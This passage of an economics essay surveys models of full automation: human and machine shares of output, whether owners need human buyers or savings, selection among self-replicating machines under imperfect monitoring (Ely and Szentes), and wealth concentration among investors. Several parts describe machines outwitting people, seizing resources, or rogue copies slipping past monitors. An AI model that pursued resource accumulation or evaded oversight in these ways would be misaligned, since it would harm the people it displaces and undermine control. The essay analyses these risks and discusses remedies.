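where T is land, Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of people and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivities. For illustration, let T be 1 and α be ½, so that half of output goes to whoever owns the land. Let a person have productivity 1 and a machine 4, and let each need 1 unit to subsist. When numbers have settled down, the economy looks like this:

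| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (no machines exist) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| People | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Half each | 0.93 | 2.18 | 3.11 |
| Machines | 0 | 4 | 4 |

When people own all the land, machines earn just enough for their own upkeep; Korinek calls them "emancipated but broke". A person's wage is only 0.25, a quarter of subsistence, but people also collect the rent, so the land supports a third more of them than it did without machines. The human population grows until people live at subsistence; if it stayed at 1, each person would get 1.25. A machine with a productivity below 2 would not help, because it would add less to output than it used up.

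Output is highest when machines own everything, but then there are no humans to consume it. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, concludes that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible". A person looking for work in that economy would earn an eighth of what they need to subsist.

Which row applies depends on ownership, which can change. Machines might start with property, or acquire it because they are more productive and more patient than people. They might also outwit people or use force to take resources outside the market, as a computer virus does in Korinek's example. He calls the contest a Malthusian race because each side's numbers depend on how much of the fixed resource it secures. Corporations could also compete in this race. He argues that high-tech companies already absorb large amounts of resources to maintain and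 improve themselves, while their shareholders have very limited control.

Korinek then supposes that machine productivity keeps growing. He finds that the human wage and the human population both tend to zero unless one of three conditions holds: machines have no property rights, machines have no use for any of the fixed-supply inputs to people's goods, or human labour is essential to something machines need. Full automation rules out the third condition by definition. The second fails because food needs land and energy, which machines also use. The outcome therefore depends on whether machines have property rights.

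It may be stricter than necessary, though. In the example above, if people keep half the land while machine productivity doubles from 4 to 8, the human population rises from 0.93 to 1.66. Wages fall, but higher rents more than make up for it. People can therefore survive alongside machines that own property, provided people don't gradually lose their own. One of Korinek's policy options, a "human reservation", would give people restricted property rights, presumably ones they couldn't sell. The others are a regular subsistence income and steering technological progress.

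He also applies the framework to the American national accounts. In the second quarter of 2018, human consumption was 68% of GDP and what he calls machine absorption was 18%. He thinks the machine figure is much too low, because firms record most spending on AI as a current expense. It is also too high in one respect, because it includes all investment, even home construction.

### Why gains from trade may not be enough to live on

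Economists often answer fears about automation with the theory of comparative advantage. According to this theory, people can still specialise and trade even if machines are better at everything, because the machines' advantage is larger in some tasks than in others. Pethokoukis (2022), in *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, raised this argument with Korinek, who replied that the theory implies both sides gain from trade, but not that either side earns enough to live on.

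Suppose that a machine can produce 100 meals or carry out 200 repairs a day, while a person with hardly any land can produce a tenth of a meal or carry out one repair. The machine is 1,000 times as good at meals but only 200 times as good at repairs, so the person should do repairs. The machine's owner will give up to half a meal for a repair, because the machine could have made half a meal in the time it takes to do one. Trade can therefore raise the person's income from a tenth of a meal a day to half a meal, but a person who needs a whole meal a day still starves. If the machine later becomes twice as fast at repairs, the most that anyone will give for a repair drops to a quarter of a meal.

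The theory does guarantee that people who trade freely do at least as well as they would working alone. That guarantee is worth a great deal to someone with a good field, but someone without one could produce little alone and so is guaranteed very little.

### Who would want growth for its own sake

The leak in the worked example closes only if somebody, or some process, puts growth first. In von Neumann's economy nobody has to want growth, because he assumes that owners reinvest everything. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* sets out an extension from 1960 by the economist Michio Morishima, in which owners consume a fraction c of their profits. With a profit rate of r, the economy then grows at

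g = (1 − c)r.

In the example, automation raises r from 18% to 30%. The technology doesn't determine c, the share of profits that the owners consume. If they consume 40%, growth falls back to 18%, the same rate as when every machine had attendants to feed.

Radner's planner cares only about the final stock, but it is hard to say why anyone would do so for long. Kurz and Salvadori quote the economist Lionel McKenzie's objection to another model with a fixed end date. He argued that there is no natural way to choose the last period, or to value what remains at the end without considering its later uses. The objection applies even more to a planner who values only what remains at the end. If each planner hands the stock to a successor with the same aim, it never gets used for anything. A government preparing for war does have a date in mind and a use for the stock, but only for a while.

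Korinek cites the claim that a sufficiently intelligent entity would accumulate resources whatever its final goals, because resources help with almost any goal. An AI system that did this would pursue growth only as a means, like Growiec and Prettner's paperclip planner, and would treat people's food as a loss of resources unless its final goals included feeding them.

Kurz and Salvadori also compare von Neumann's model with Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu's 1954 model, which became the standard theory of competitive markets. Arrow and Debreu assume that everyone starts out owning enough to survive. They thought this assumption played the same role as von Neumann's requirement that every process involve every good, but Kurz and Salvadori disagree. Consumers in Arrow and Debreu's model survive on what they own, whereas von Neumann's workers survive because production uses them. Full automation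 would therefore end the workers' claim to food, but consumers would keep theirs as long as they kept their property.

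## Whether an automated economy needs human buyers

Many people think that even people who own nothing would still be able to consume, because firms need customers. On this view, if nobody earned a wage, nobody could buy bread or cars, and bakers and carmakers would go bankrupt, so owners would keep everybody supplied out of self-interest.

A single firm would lose money by paying people just so they can buy its products. Suppose it gives 100 to people whose work it doesn't need, and they spend all of it on the firm's products, which cost 60 to make. The firm gets its 100 back, but is 60 worse off than if it had kept the money and made nothing. The same is true of owners as a group, because giving people money to buy the owners' goods amounts to giving them the goods. The argument that owners need human buyers can work only if the whole economy would break down without mass consumption, and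 owners would lose more from that than the goods cost to make.

### An old quarrel about gluts

Economists have disagreed about this for two centuries. Luxemburg's *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913) traces the dispute from the slumps after the Napoleonic Wars to the Russian Marxists of her own time. By Luxemburg's account, some people blamed the early slumps on too much production and wanted to wait until buyers had cleared the unsold stock. Others blamed too little production and thought that producing more would restore the balance, presumably because producers would then have more to exchange with one another.

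The Swiss economist Simonde de Sismondi thought that competition pushed manufacturers to produce more than people could afford to buy. Luxemburg quotes him as writing that in England he had seen "production increasing, whilst enjoyments were diminishing". He also gave an early description of full automation. He told David Ricardo that if wealth was all that mattered, the only thing left to wish for was a king alone on the island, turning a crank so that automata did all the work of England.

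Sismondi meant the example of the king and his automata as a reproach to economists who had forgotten what wealth was for. It doesn't show that such an economy would break down. The king doesn't need buyers, because he already owns everything the automata make.

Around 1900, the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky went further. In the passages that Luxemburg quotes, he argues that every new product gives its maker the means to buy something else, so production creates its own market as long as industries grow in the right proportions. Total demand can then rise while consumption falls. He says workers in such an economy would make machines and their own food in order to make more machines and food the next year, and so on forever.

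The AK economy from the earlier examples (A = 0.30, with 5% wear) can behave in this way. In the table, output starts at 100, consumption falls by 5 each year, and the rest of output goes into machines.

| Year | Consumption | New machines | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 2 | 55 | 52 | 107 |
| 3 | 50 | 67 | 117 |
| 4 | 45 | 87 | 132 |

All the output is sold, and sales grow faster every year. Luxemburg objected that figures like these prove only that the sums add up. She complained that Tugan-Baranovsky had copied Marx's tables with different numbers and then treated them as evidence of how capitalists behave. The complaint applies to this table too, which doesn't explain why anybody would want 87 worth of new machines in year 4.

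Karl Kautsky, another Marxist, thought Tugan-Baranovsky had mistaken a long supply chain for one independent of consumption. A peasant household once grew flax and made its own linen. By Kautsky's time, hundreds of firms might contribute to one shirt, including the makers of the rails and steam engines that carried the cotton to port. Heavy industry had grown faster than clothing production, but demand for the engines still came from demand for shirts.

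Luxemburg added that machinery's share of production would rise even faster under socialism, where production would serve only human needs, because it rises wherever labour becomes more productive. A rising share therefore doesn't show whether production serves people. A high reinvestment rate doesn't show this either, since the Ramsey planner reinvests 87% of output for people's benefit.

### When demand falls short

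Leaving aside government and foreign trade, firms sell either consumer goods or capital goods such as machines. Demand falls short when people want to save more than anybody wants to invest.

Suppose output is 100 and all of it goes to owners, who save half their income but invest only 30 in new machines because they see no others worth building. Firms then sell 80 and have 20 left over, so they produce less. Incomes and saving fall until output is 60, when the half that owners save equals the 30 they invest. This is the kind of slump Sismondi feared, and it hurts the owners as well.

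Even if an automated economy needs buyers, that gives people without an income only a weak claim to be fed. Owners could end a slump in demand by consuming more themselves, building more machines, or lending to a government that spends the money on weapons. Giving poor people money to spend would also work, and would cost owners little while factories stand idle, but each owner would prefer that the others paid.

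Tugan-Baranovsky's loop avoids the slump if owners always want more machines. In an AK economy, where a machine yields the same number of new machines however many there are, such owners always have a reason to invest. Owners who value machines only for what consumers will eventually buy would stop investing once they expected no consumers. The case for needing human buyers is therefore strongest during the transition to full automation, when many firms own biscuit factories that can't easily switch to making computer chips, and weakest afterwards, when machines can build whatever their owners want.

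### Companies that trade only with each other

*Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, describes a modern economic loop with no workers. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants a car to take her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the executive with software and robots because each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the company, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep building mines, roads and factories without supplying anything to people.

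In his simplest version, one company buys steel and sells mining robots, while another buys mining robots and sells steel. They could in principle go on trading until they had turned everything within reach into steel and robots.

Alexander had doubts about this himself. He reasoned that the first companies had to sell to people, and the next ones to companies that sold to people, so nobody would pay to set up a loop of companies that served no one. He also thought, though he wasn't sure, that the chain of owners should end with human stockholders even if funds own other funds. A loop might still form by accident, perhaps through a long chain of companies in which each one's aims differ slightly from those of the company it serves. He noted that two pricing algorithms had once driven the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million without anyone intending it.

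The economist Robert P. Murphy called these worries baseless in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), published by the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market think tank. He acknowledges that some of his objections are minor. One is that a perfectly closed loop would violate the laws of thermodynamics, but sunlight and fresh ore could make up for physical losses. Another is that companies that turned one unit of steel into one robot and back again would earn no return, even though long-term interest rates are generally positive. But if 100 robots dig enough ore for 130 new ones before they wear out, the loop earns 30% at constant prices, like the machines without attendants in von Neumann's model.

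Murphy argues mainly from prices and property. Vineyards are expensive because drinkers value wine, so the profit of everyone who helps make wine depends on what drinkers want. Firms that offer nothing people want will lose money and close. The steel loop also needs ore, and if people own the ore, the robots can't multiply without their permission. Machines would control only what they had acquired by serving the original human owners.

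In *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords*, a post on his blog, Murphy (2016) responded to a reader who asked why very productive robots couldn't lawfully buy all the land and raw materials. Murphy thought that owners don't lose control by accident. He compared the robots to enslaved people in the United States in 1855, who could not have formed a separate economy unless a slaveholder intended it or a property title changed. He allowed that someone in the year 2300 might deliberately release robots to explore the solar system, but he didn't think humanity needed to worry about that. The reader replied that the original owners could still gradually use up their capital and end up living off charity, without anyone violating their property rights.

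I think Murphy is right that a loop needs an owner who wants what it produces, but this protects people only if the owner wants something for people. A pension fund meets this condition, since pensioners eventually withdraw the money and spend it. If a fund's charter required it to reinvest everything and nobody could withdraw from it, its order for mining robots would still be as much a final demand as a drinker's order for wine. Murphy prefers the word "customers" to "consumers" because charities and other buyers don't always buy for personal use. A machine that owned property would be a customer in the same sense, and companies that served it could be profitable without feeding anyone.

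In the Slate Star Codex post, Alexander considers a similar case, an automated charity that supports mathematical research and holds 0.1% of the world's money. He points out that 99.9% of the economy would still serve human preferences. But a fund that reinvested all its income would outgrow owners who consumed 60% of theirs, as the thriftier owner did in the earlier AK example. Starting with 0.1% of the machines, it would own half of them after about 45 years, unless law or a shortage of land stopped it. One deliberate decision to set up the fund would be enough to cause this, without any accidental loss of control.

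### The Citrini scenario

The worry about lost customers may have affected the stock market in February 2026. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is a fictional memo dated June 2028, when American unemployment is 10.2% and share prices are 38% below their peak. Citrini, a small investment research firm, wrote it with Alap Shah and presented it as a scenario, not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo might have partly caused that week's fall in the market.

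In the scenario, firms replace office workers with AI, and the workers spend less. Firms that sell to them lose revenue, so they cut costs by buying more AI and dismissing more workers. Many of those dismissed take lower-paid jobs, which pushes down wages in those jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up earning $45,000 driving for Uber. Citrini calls the result "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy, since machines don't buy discretionary goods.

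Citrini also explains why weak demand wouldn't stop firms from automating. A firm that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by $15 million, so the change is attractive even to a firm that is losing customers.

Whether total demand falls depends on where the money goes. Of the $30 million the staff have lost, $15 million goes to suppliers of AI, and the firm keeps the other $15 million as profit if its sales don't fall. If the suppliers spend their share on building data centres and the firm's owners spend or invest theirs, demand needn't fall. If the owners save their share and nobody borrows it to invest, demand falls by about $15 million, and the firm's own sales may soon fall too.

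Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, made a similar argument in its reply. When output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too, so output can't surge while total demand collapses. Demand would fall for long only if redistribution kept failing and investment opportunities ran out at the same time. Citadel Securities also expected heavy demand for computing power to raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. It saw little sign of workers being displaced in the American data that February, when job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier.

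The accounting rule proves less than it seems to, because it also holds in a slump, when output and demand fall together. The argument about investment and redistribution is stronger, and it is plausible while there are still profitable things to build. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, adds that cheaper goods would raise the purchasing power of people who earn less. That is true of people with some money, but lower prices don't help anyone who has no income.

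Citadel Securities says that profits can keep up demand because they "can be reinvested, distributed, taxed, or spent". Even if that is right, people without wages may get nothing. Reinvested profits buy machines, and distributed profits go to people who already own shares. Only taxation gives people who own nothing and can't sell their work a claim on profits, and only if the government spends the money on them. Citadel Securities expects democracies facing mass displacement to respond with fiscal policy, in which case people would be fed because they could vote, not because firms needed them as customers.

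The two sides are therefore arguing about whether the economy would crash, which is a different question from whether people would be supplied with goods. The more investment can replace lost consumer spending, the less people can rely on being needed as buyers.

### Whether owners need workers' savings

Owners who don't need workers as buyers might still need their savings to pay for machines. This is the dependence that ends with what Edhan and Hellman call breakaway. They measure how close an economy is to it with

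B = σₖYₖ + σₐYₐ − T,

where Yₖ is income from physical capital, Yₐ is income from artificial labour, and each σ is the fraction of that income that its recipients save. (The notation here is slightly simplified.) T is the investment needed to replace whatever wears out and to automate further tasks at a given pace. Automation can finance itself when B is zero or more.

The invented figures below show how an economy could reach this point while getting poorer. T is 26 throughout.

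| Source of income | Share saved | Income before | Saving before | Income after | Saving after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 30% | 40 | 12 | 38 | 11.4 |
| Artificial labour | 40% | 30 | 12 | 40 | 16 |
| Wages | 10% | 30 | 3 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Total | | 100 | 27 | 95 | 29.1 |
| Total without wages | | 70 | 24 | 78 | 27.4 |

Before the change, B is −2, so the programme needs two of the three units that workers save. After the change, B is 1.4, even though output has fallen by 5%. The amount workers can consume from their wages has dropped from 27 to 15.3, but this does not interrupt the investment.

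Automation can reduce output in Edhan and Hellman's benchmark model if it moves too many tasks to too little artificial labour. Automating another task in the model raises output only if artificial labour has more total capacity than human labour, after adjusting for how much AI helps people with the tasks they still do.

Reaching breakaway doesn't guarantee staying there. Edhan and Hellman require that further automation not push B back below zero, which is hard if the remaining tasks are expensive to automate. In their simplest version, the cost of a given pace of automation doubles when the share of tasks that people still do halves. If 6 of the 26 units were spent on automating new tasks, halving that share would raise T to 32, and savings of 27.4 would no longer cover it. They suggest that the required pace might slow as fewer tasks remain, which would limit the cost. But they take that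 pace as given, so their model shows when owners could go on without workers' money but not why they would want to.

An economy could reach breakaway while people still do many jobs, or automate nearly everything and still depend on workers' savings. Wages might also hold up for a long time. If AI doubled what workers contributed to their remaining tasks each time the number of those tasks halved, the two effects on total wages would cancel out.

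In a 2012 model by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff, which Edhan and Hellman cite as a contrast, machines displace workers, who then have less income to save, so the economy builds less capital. Sismondi feared instead that too little spending would leave goods unsold. Giving workers more money to spend would help sell those goods, but it would help build machines only if workers saved some of it.

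The difference from breakaway depends largely on who saves. If workers in the table saved 50% of their income and everyone else saved 5%, the same change in incomes would reduce total saving from 18.5 to 12.4. The owners' own saving would rise, but only from 3.5 to 3.9. An investment programme that needed 18 could no longer continue, so owners would have a selfish reason to protect wages. Owners therefore still need workers' savings if they consume nearly all their own income, but can soon do without those savings if they reinvest heavily.

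## Models of selection among machines and investors

In the earlier AK example, the owner who spent less on human consumption came to own about 98% of the machines. As thrifty owners come to hold more of the economy's property, human consumption can shrink as a share of output even if nobody decides to spend less on people. Biologists use the word selection for this kind of process, in which whatever multiplies fastest becomes most common. Economists have modelled it for machines that build copies of themselves and for investors who build up wealth. People end up with nothing in the main machine model, but in the investor models their share often only shrinks.

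### Machines that build copies of themselves

The starkest result comes from *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economic theorists Ely and Szentes (2024). In their model economy, hardware and electricity together produce output, which can become either new hardware or consumption goods. The supply of electricity is fixed. Hardware lasts for one period, so some output must always go into replacing it. People own all the firms and electricity, and spend their income on consumption goods.

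Software determines how each machine divides its output. A machine of type h first makes h copies of itself, including its software, and makes consumption goods only with the output left over. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets, so people can still unplug any machine.

Suppose output is F(H, E) = 4HE/(H + E), where H is the number of machines and E is electricity, and suppose there is one unit of electricity. Consumption is then output minus the H units that replace the old machines.

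| Machines | Output | Replacement | Human consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

(This example relaxes the paper's Inada condition, which would make the first sliver of hardware infinitely productive. The condition in any case conflicts with the paper's other assumption that one machine can produce only so much.)

People do best with one machine, which makes one copy of itself and one unit of consumption goods. Ely and Szentes call this the efficient economy. With three machines, each gets a third of the electricity, which is just enough to make one copy of itself. Output is 50% higher than in the efficient economy, but all of it consists of machines. Unlike an economy on von Neumann's fastest growth path, the three-machine economy doesn't grow, because it has no spare electricity.

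### How prices treat a rogue machine

A copying error could create a few machines of type 1.1, which make 1.1 copies of themselves instead of one. Ely and Szentes call an economy stable if rogue machines of every type die out or stay negligible. Whether the efficient economy is stable depends on what buyers can find out about a machine's software.

If software is transparent, each type of machine can have its own price. Suppose ordinary machines sell for 1 and any type above 1 sells for nothing. A firm that runs a type-1.1 machine at full power pays 1 for electricity, as in the efficient economy, and gets 1.1 worthless copies and 0.9 units of consumption goods. It loses 0.1, so it unplugs the machine, and the type dies out.

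That is the idea behind the paper's first theorem, which states that with transparent software some efficient equilibria are stable. Transparency allows protective prices but doesn't guarantee them, so other efficient equilibria are unstable. For example, if every type sold for 1, a firm would break even on the type-1.1 machine and lose nothing by running it at full power, so the type would spread.

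If software is completely opaque, all machines sell at the same price and get the same amount of electricity. The ratio of type-1.1 machines to ordinary ones then grows by 10% a generation, or about 117-fold in 50 generations. A type that started as one machine in a million would by then be about one in 8,500 and still growing. By the second theorem, the only stable equilibrium is the one with no human consumption. That equilibrium resists invasion only because each machine has too little electricity to make more than one copy, whatever its software.

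Owning property doesn't help people in that equilibrium, unlike in Arrow and Debreu's model. People still own all the firms and electricity, but the prices of machines and electricity have fallen to zero because no amount of electricity will make these machines produce anything for people.

### Why a small deviation pays

In the third version, which Ely and Szentes consider the most realistic, buyers see a signal of how many copies a machine's maker produced. The signal is the true number plus a random error of at most a in either direction. Ordinary machines make one copy, so their signals lie between 1 − a and 1 + a, and buyers treat any machine with a signal in that range as ordinary. Buyers can detect a maker of slightly more than one copy only if the error is close to its upper limit.

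To find the least that such a type can achieve, Ely and Szentes suppose that buyers destroy every copy whose signal falls outside the range. The number of copies that survive is then, on average, h·G(1 + a − h), where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. Equation 9 in the paper gives the slope of that expression, which is the effect of raising h a little:

G(1 + a − h) − h·g(1 + a − h),

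where g is the probability density of the error. The G term is the gain from making more copies, reduced by the chance that buyers catch them. The g term is the loss because a higher h makes detection more likely. When h is barely above 1, buyers hardly ever catch the machine, so the gain is close to 1. Errors right at the upper limit almost never happen, so the loss is close to 0. For small deviations, the penalty shrinks faster than the reproductive advantage, and some type slightly above 1 can always invade.

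The third theorem follows: unless monitoring is perfect, the only stable equilibrium has zero human consumption, however precise the signals are.

For example, let the error be at most 0.1, most often near zero and tapering evenly to nothing at the limits.

| Copies made | Chance of detection | Surviving copies per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.125% | 1.004 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
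| 1.1 | 50% | 0.55 |

The type-1.1 machine, which did well when software was opaque, now dies out. Under this penalty, a rogue machine can make at most about 1.01 copies, so its type takes about 140 generations to double relative to ordinary machines. If the largest error is 0.01 instead of 0.1, doubling takes about 14,000 generations. A milder penalty would make doubling faster. The theorem is therefore less alarming than it sounds if monitoring is good and a generation of machines lasts a year. It is more alarming if a generation lasts a week.

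### Whether the theorem would hold in practice

The third theorem relies on errors near the limit being very rare, which Ely and Szentes ensure by assuming a continuous probability density. If errors of every size up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch a type-1.01 machine 5% of the time, and it would leave an average of only 0.96 surviving copies. A harsh enough penalty would then keep every rogue type out. So the result depends on the noise's distribution as well as its presence, though noise that tapers off is probably more common.

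Buyers in the model also always treat a signal in the normal range as proof that a machine is ordinary, which is reasonable while rogue machines are extremely rare. If a tenth of all machines were rogue, a sensible buyer would pay less for a machine with a high signal, even one within the normal range. Ely and Szentes show that the efficient economy can't resist a small invasion of rogue machines, but they don't trace what happens once these machines are common enough to change prices.

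The assumption that machines install their own software and that nobody can replace it matters more in practice. Ely and Szentes give robots that build robots as a literal example, and AI used to train AI as a looser one that already exists. But in both cases, somebody could wipe the new machine and install a verified copy. If firms did this to a random tenth of all machines in each generation, a type that made 1.1 copies of itself would be left with 0.99, and would die out even if its software were fully opaque. A type that put all its output into copies would make two in the efficient economy, so firms would have to wipe more than half of all machines to stop it. Replacing the software would not help if the verified copy itself contained the error.

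The model also leaves out laws and audits. Each price reflects a single noisy signal, whereas an auditor could combine many. With errors like those in the table, the average over 100 machines of one lineage would typically be off by only about 0.004, so an extra 0.01 copies per machine would be quite easy to detect, provided that somebody had recorded which machine built which.

People also can't go back to running machines by hand. If they could, a firm could make an enormous profit in the economy with no consumption. Electricity is free there, so the firm could use one hand-controlled machine to produce nearly 4 units, put 1 towards a replacement and sell nearly 3 to people who currently get nothing. Consumption can stay at zero only if people have lost the ability to run machines by hand, or if somebody stops them.

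Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an economics blog post about an earlier draft, suggests three other changes to the model. Rising costs could slow the machines' reproduction, rogue machines could grow at the expense of other machines instead of people, and people could offer machines contracts instead of only destroying the ones they catch. Contracts wouldn't work on the machines in the current model, which follow a fixed rule whatever they are offered, but they might work on AI systems that respond to rewards.

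The assumptions about software and audits seem least likely to hold, since the makers and buyers of machines would have to neglect fairly cheap precautions for many generations. But they would take those precautions only if they had a reason to. In the efficient economy with machines priced at 1, a firm that happens to own a type-1.1 machine loses nothing by running it, so it has no reason to look for the fault.

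### Savers and spenders

Selection among owners can occur without copying errors. Suppose two owners, a spender and a saver, start with equal wealth. At the start of each year, the spender consumes 4% of their wealth and the saver consumes 0.1%. Each earns 20% on the rest.

| | At the start | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Spender's wealth | 1 | 1.4 million |
| Saver's wealth | 1 | 75 million |
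| Spender's share of wealth | 50% | 1.8% |
| Spender's yearly consumption | 0.04 | 56,000 |
| Saver's yearly consumption | 0.001 | 75,000 |
| Both owners' consumption as a share of all wealth | 2.05% | 0.17% |

Neither owner changes their habits, but the share of all wealth they together consume each year falls from about 2% to less than 0.2%. The spender still ends up consuming 1.4 million times as much as at the start, and consumes more than the saver for the first 92 years. An outside observer might nonetheless conclude from the falling share that the economy had turned against consumption.

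Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, survey the theory behind such examples. In the early 1980s they began asking whether markets shift wealth towards rational decision-makers, and they found that rationality alone doesn't ensure this. In their simplest case, where utility is logarithmic (θ = 1 in the Ramsey rule), an owner with discount factor β consumes a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each period, so the spender's discount factor is 0.96 and the saver's is 0.999. Both plan optimally for their own preferences, but the spender's plan makes them poorer relative to the saver.

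In general, Blume and Easley give each owner a survival index,

s = log β − I,

where I measures how far the owner's beliefs about future events are from the truth. An owner whose index is below somebody else's eventually vanishes, which means that their consumption tends to zero. For example, suppose the true chance of a good harvest is 60% each year. If the saver wrongly thinks it is 50%, the mistake costs about 0.02, and their index is −0.021. The spender's is −0.041 even with perfectly accurate beliefs, so the mistaken saver still takes over.

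Consumption tends to zero in this result because Blume and Easley assume that total output has an upper limit. Suppose output is always 100 a year, and the spender and saver again start with equal wealth. The spender consumes about 98 in the first year, 43 after 100 years and 1.4 after 200. Both have the same habits as in the growing economy, but because output is fixed, the spender's consumption falls as their share shrinks.

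If the economy grows without limit, an owner's eventual share of wealth depends on θ from the Ramsey rule as well as on patience and accurate beliefs. Fast growth favours owners with a low θ, who still want more when they are already very rich. In the earlier AK economy, an owner with θ = 1 and a discount rate of 4% lets consumption grow by 21% a year. An owner with θ = 2 and a discount rate of 1% is more patient but lets consumption grow by only 12% a year, and so ends up with almost none of the wealth.

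Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, also show that the survival index can fail if markets are incomplete, meaning that people can't trade claims on every possible future event. Overconfident investors may then push up the price of an asset so far that well-informed investors sensibly choose to consume more and save less. The investors who consume more are again the ones who disappear from the market, so this result doesn't imply that consumption is protected in general.

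Something similar can happen to firms. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms that don't maximise profits lose resources, so economists can assume that surviving firms do. But in a 1999 paper cited in Blume and Easley's survey, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed that in an uncertain world, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends will almost surely fail eventually. Firms following some other rules have a chance of lasting forever, so after a long time, practically all surviving firms might be ones that didn't serve their owners best. This supports Pueyo's worry about firms that keep everything, although such firms need investors when they start out, and investors presumably hope to be paid.

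### Who would own a fully automated economy

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, apply this reasoning to full automation. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich accumulated machines, the machines needed workers, so wages rose and returns fell. Machines that can replace workers would remove this check on inequality.

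Wealth is already much more concentrated than income. On the Gini coefficient, a scale on which 0 means everybody has the same and 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put American incomes at 0.42 and wealth at 0.75. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth at all. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1%. Trammell and Patel think income inequality might settle at around 0.95 after full automation, even if everybody saved the same fraction and earned the same return, compared with a record high of 0.63 for any country.

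But people save different fractions of their income, and they may earn different returns. Wealthy investors can buy into private companies that small savers can't, and private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to people who started out rich, saved most of their income, took the right amount of risk and could commit their heirs to doing the same.

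The right amount of risk is roughly what the Kelly rule recommends, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose an investment doubles the stake with a probability of 60% and otherwise loses it, and can be repeated indefinitely. Investors who stake a fifth of their wealth each time increase it by about 2% a round, the fastest possible long-run rate. Staking everything has a higher expected return, but it ruins 99.4% of those who try it within ten rounds. More cautious investors with θ = 2 would stake about a tenth and increase their wealth by 1.5% a round, so they would also fall behind, but more slowly.

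Trammell and Patel expect AI advisers to make everybody about equally good at choosing investments. That would remove most differences in the accuracy of beliefs, which made up half of Blume and Easley's index, so who ends up wealthy would depend more on saving. Today, a family that wastes its fortune can rebuild it from wages, but they argue that after full automation neither the family nor its heirs would be likely to recover. Even a very small difference in thrift could therefore have permanent effects.

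Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to the essay, argues that it is easy to lose track of the separate claims about how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and how much returns differ. Selection among owners requires only lasting differences in saving and a return that doesn't fall much as machines accumulate. It doesn't require the rich to earn higher returns than the poor, which is one of the more uncertain claims because AI might also make it easier to pool small savings.

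### When a small share is not enough

The spender in the example gets richer every year in goods that the economy can make more of, but not in land or energy. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for about 5% of all income today. If that share stayed the same and the return on wealth was 20%, the rent for all natural resources would be about 1% of total wealth each year.

At the start, the spender's yearly budget could rent all of those resources twice over. After 100 years, it could rent only 7% of them. If the spender needs 5% to grow enough food, the budget stops covering the rent after about 110 years, even though the budget has by then grown to nearly six million times its starting size. A spender who had bought the necessary land at the start and kept it could still eat. Korinek's proposal to reserve some property for humans is based on the same idea.

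These figures may be too optimistic for the very long run. Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to stay low for a long time, but presumably to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. At 100%, the spender could rent less than half of 1% of the resources after 100 years. The economy of savers and spenders would then resemble Ely and Szentes's, where electricity is the fixed resource.

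Taxes could slow this selection, but Trammell and Patel also suggest the more direct remedy of requiring owners to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth. If the minimum were 4%, the saver would have to spend at the same rate as the spender, and each would keep half the wealth indefinitely. American foundations already have to spend 5% of their assets a year, but at a return of 20% a foundation that did so would still grow by 14%. Owners might also get round the rule by calling research spending consumption. Trammell and Patel think a maximum spending rate might also be necessary, to stop poor people from using up assets that they and their heirs would need to live on. Both rules would slow the concentration of wealth, but neither would help people who start with no assets.

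A reader objects in a comment below the essay that AI systems, not the heirs of today's rich, will probably end up owning the capital. The reader expects the transition to quickly create new kinds of capital that AI systems know more about than human investors do. In Blume and Easley's terms, these systems would have more accurate beliefs than people, and might also be more patient. The argument is plausible if AI systems can own property and invest for themselves, but if they only advise human owners, their knowledge makes those owners richer instead.

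### Selection without anybody left to benefit

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more general version of this worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he argued against the view that evolution tends to produce more and more valuable forms of life. In one scenario, people have become software that can copy itself, and competition favours minds that work all the time over minds that also spend resources on play, art or friendship. In another, minds replace their own parts with more efficient ones bought from specialists, until the economy is extremely complex but nobody in it is conscious.

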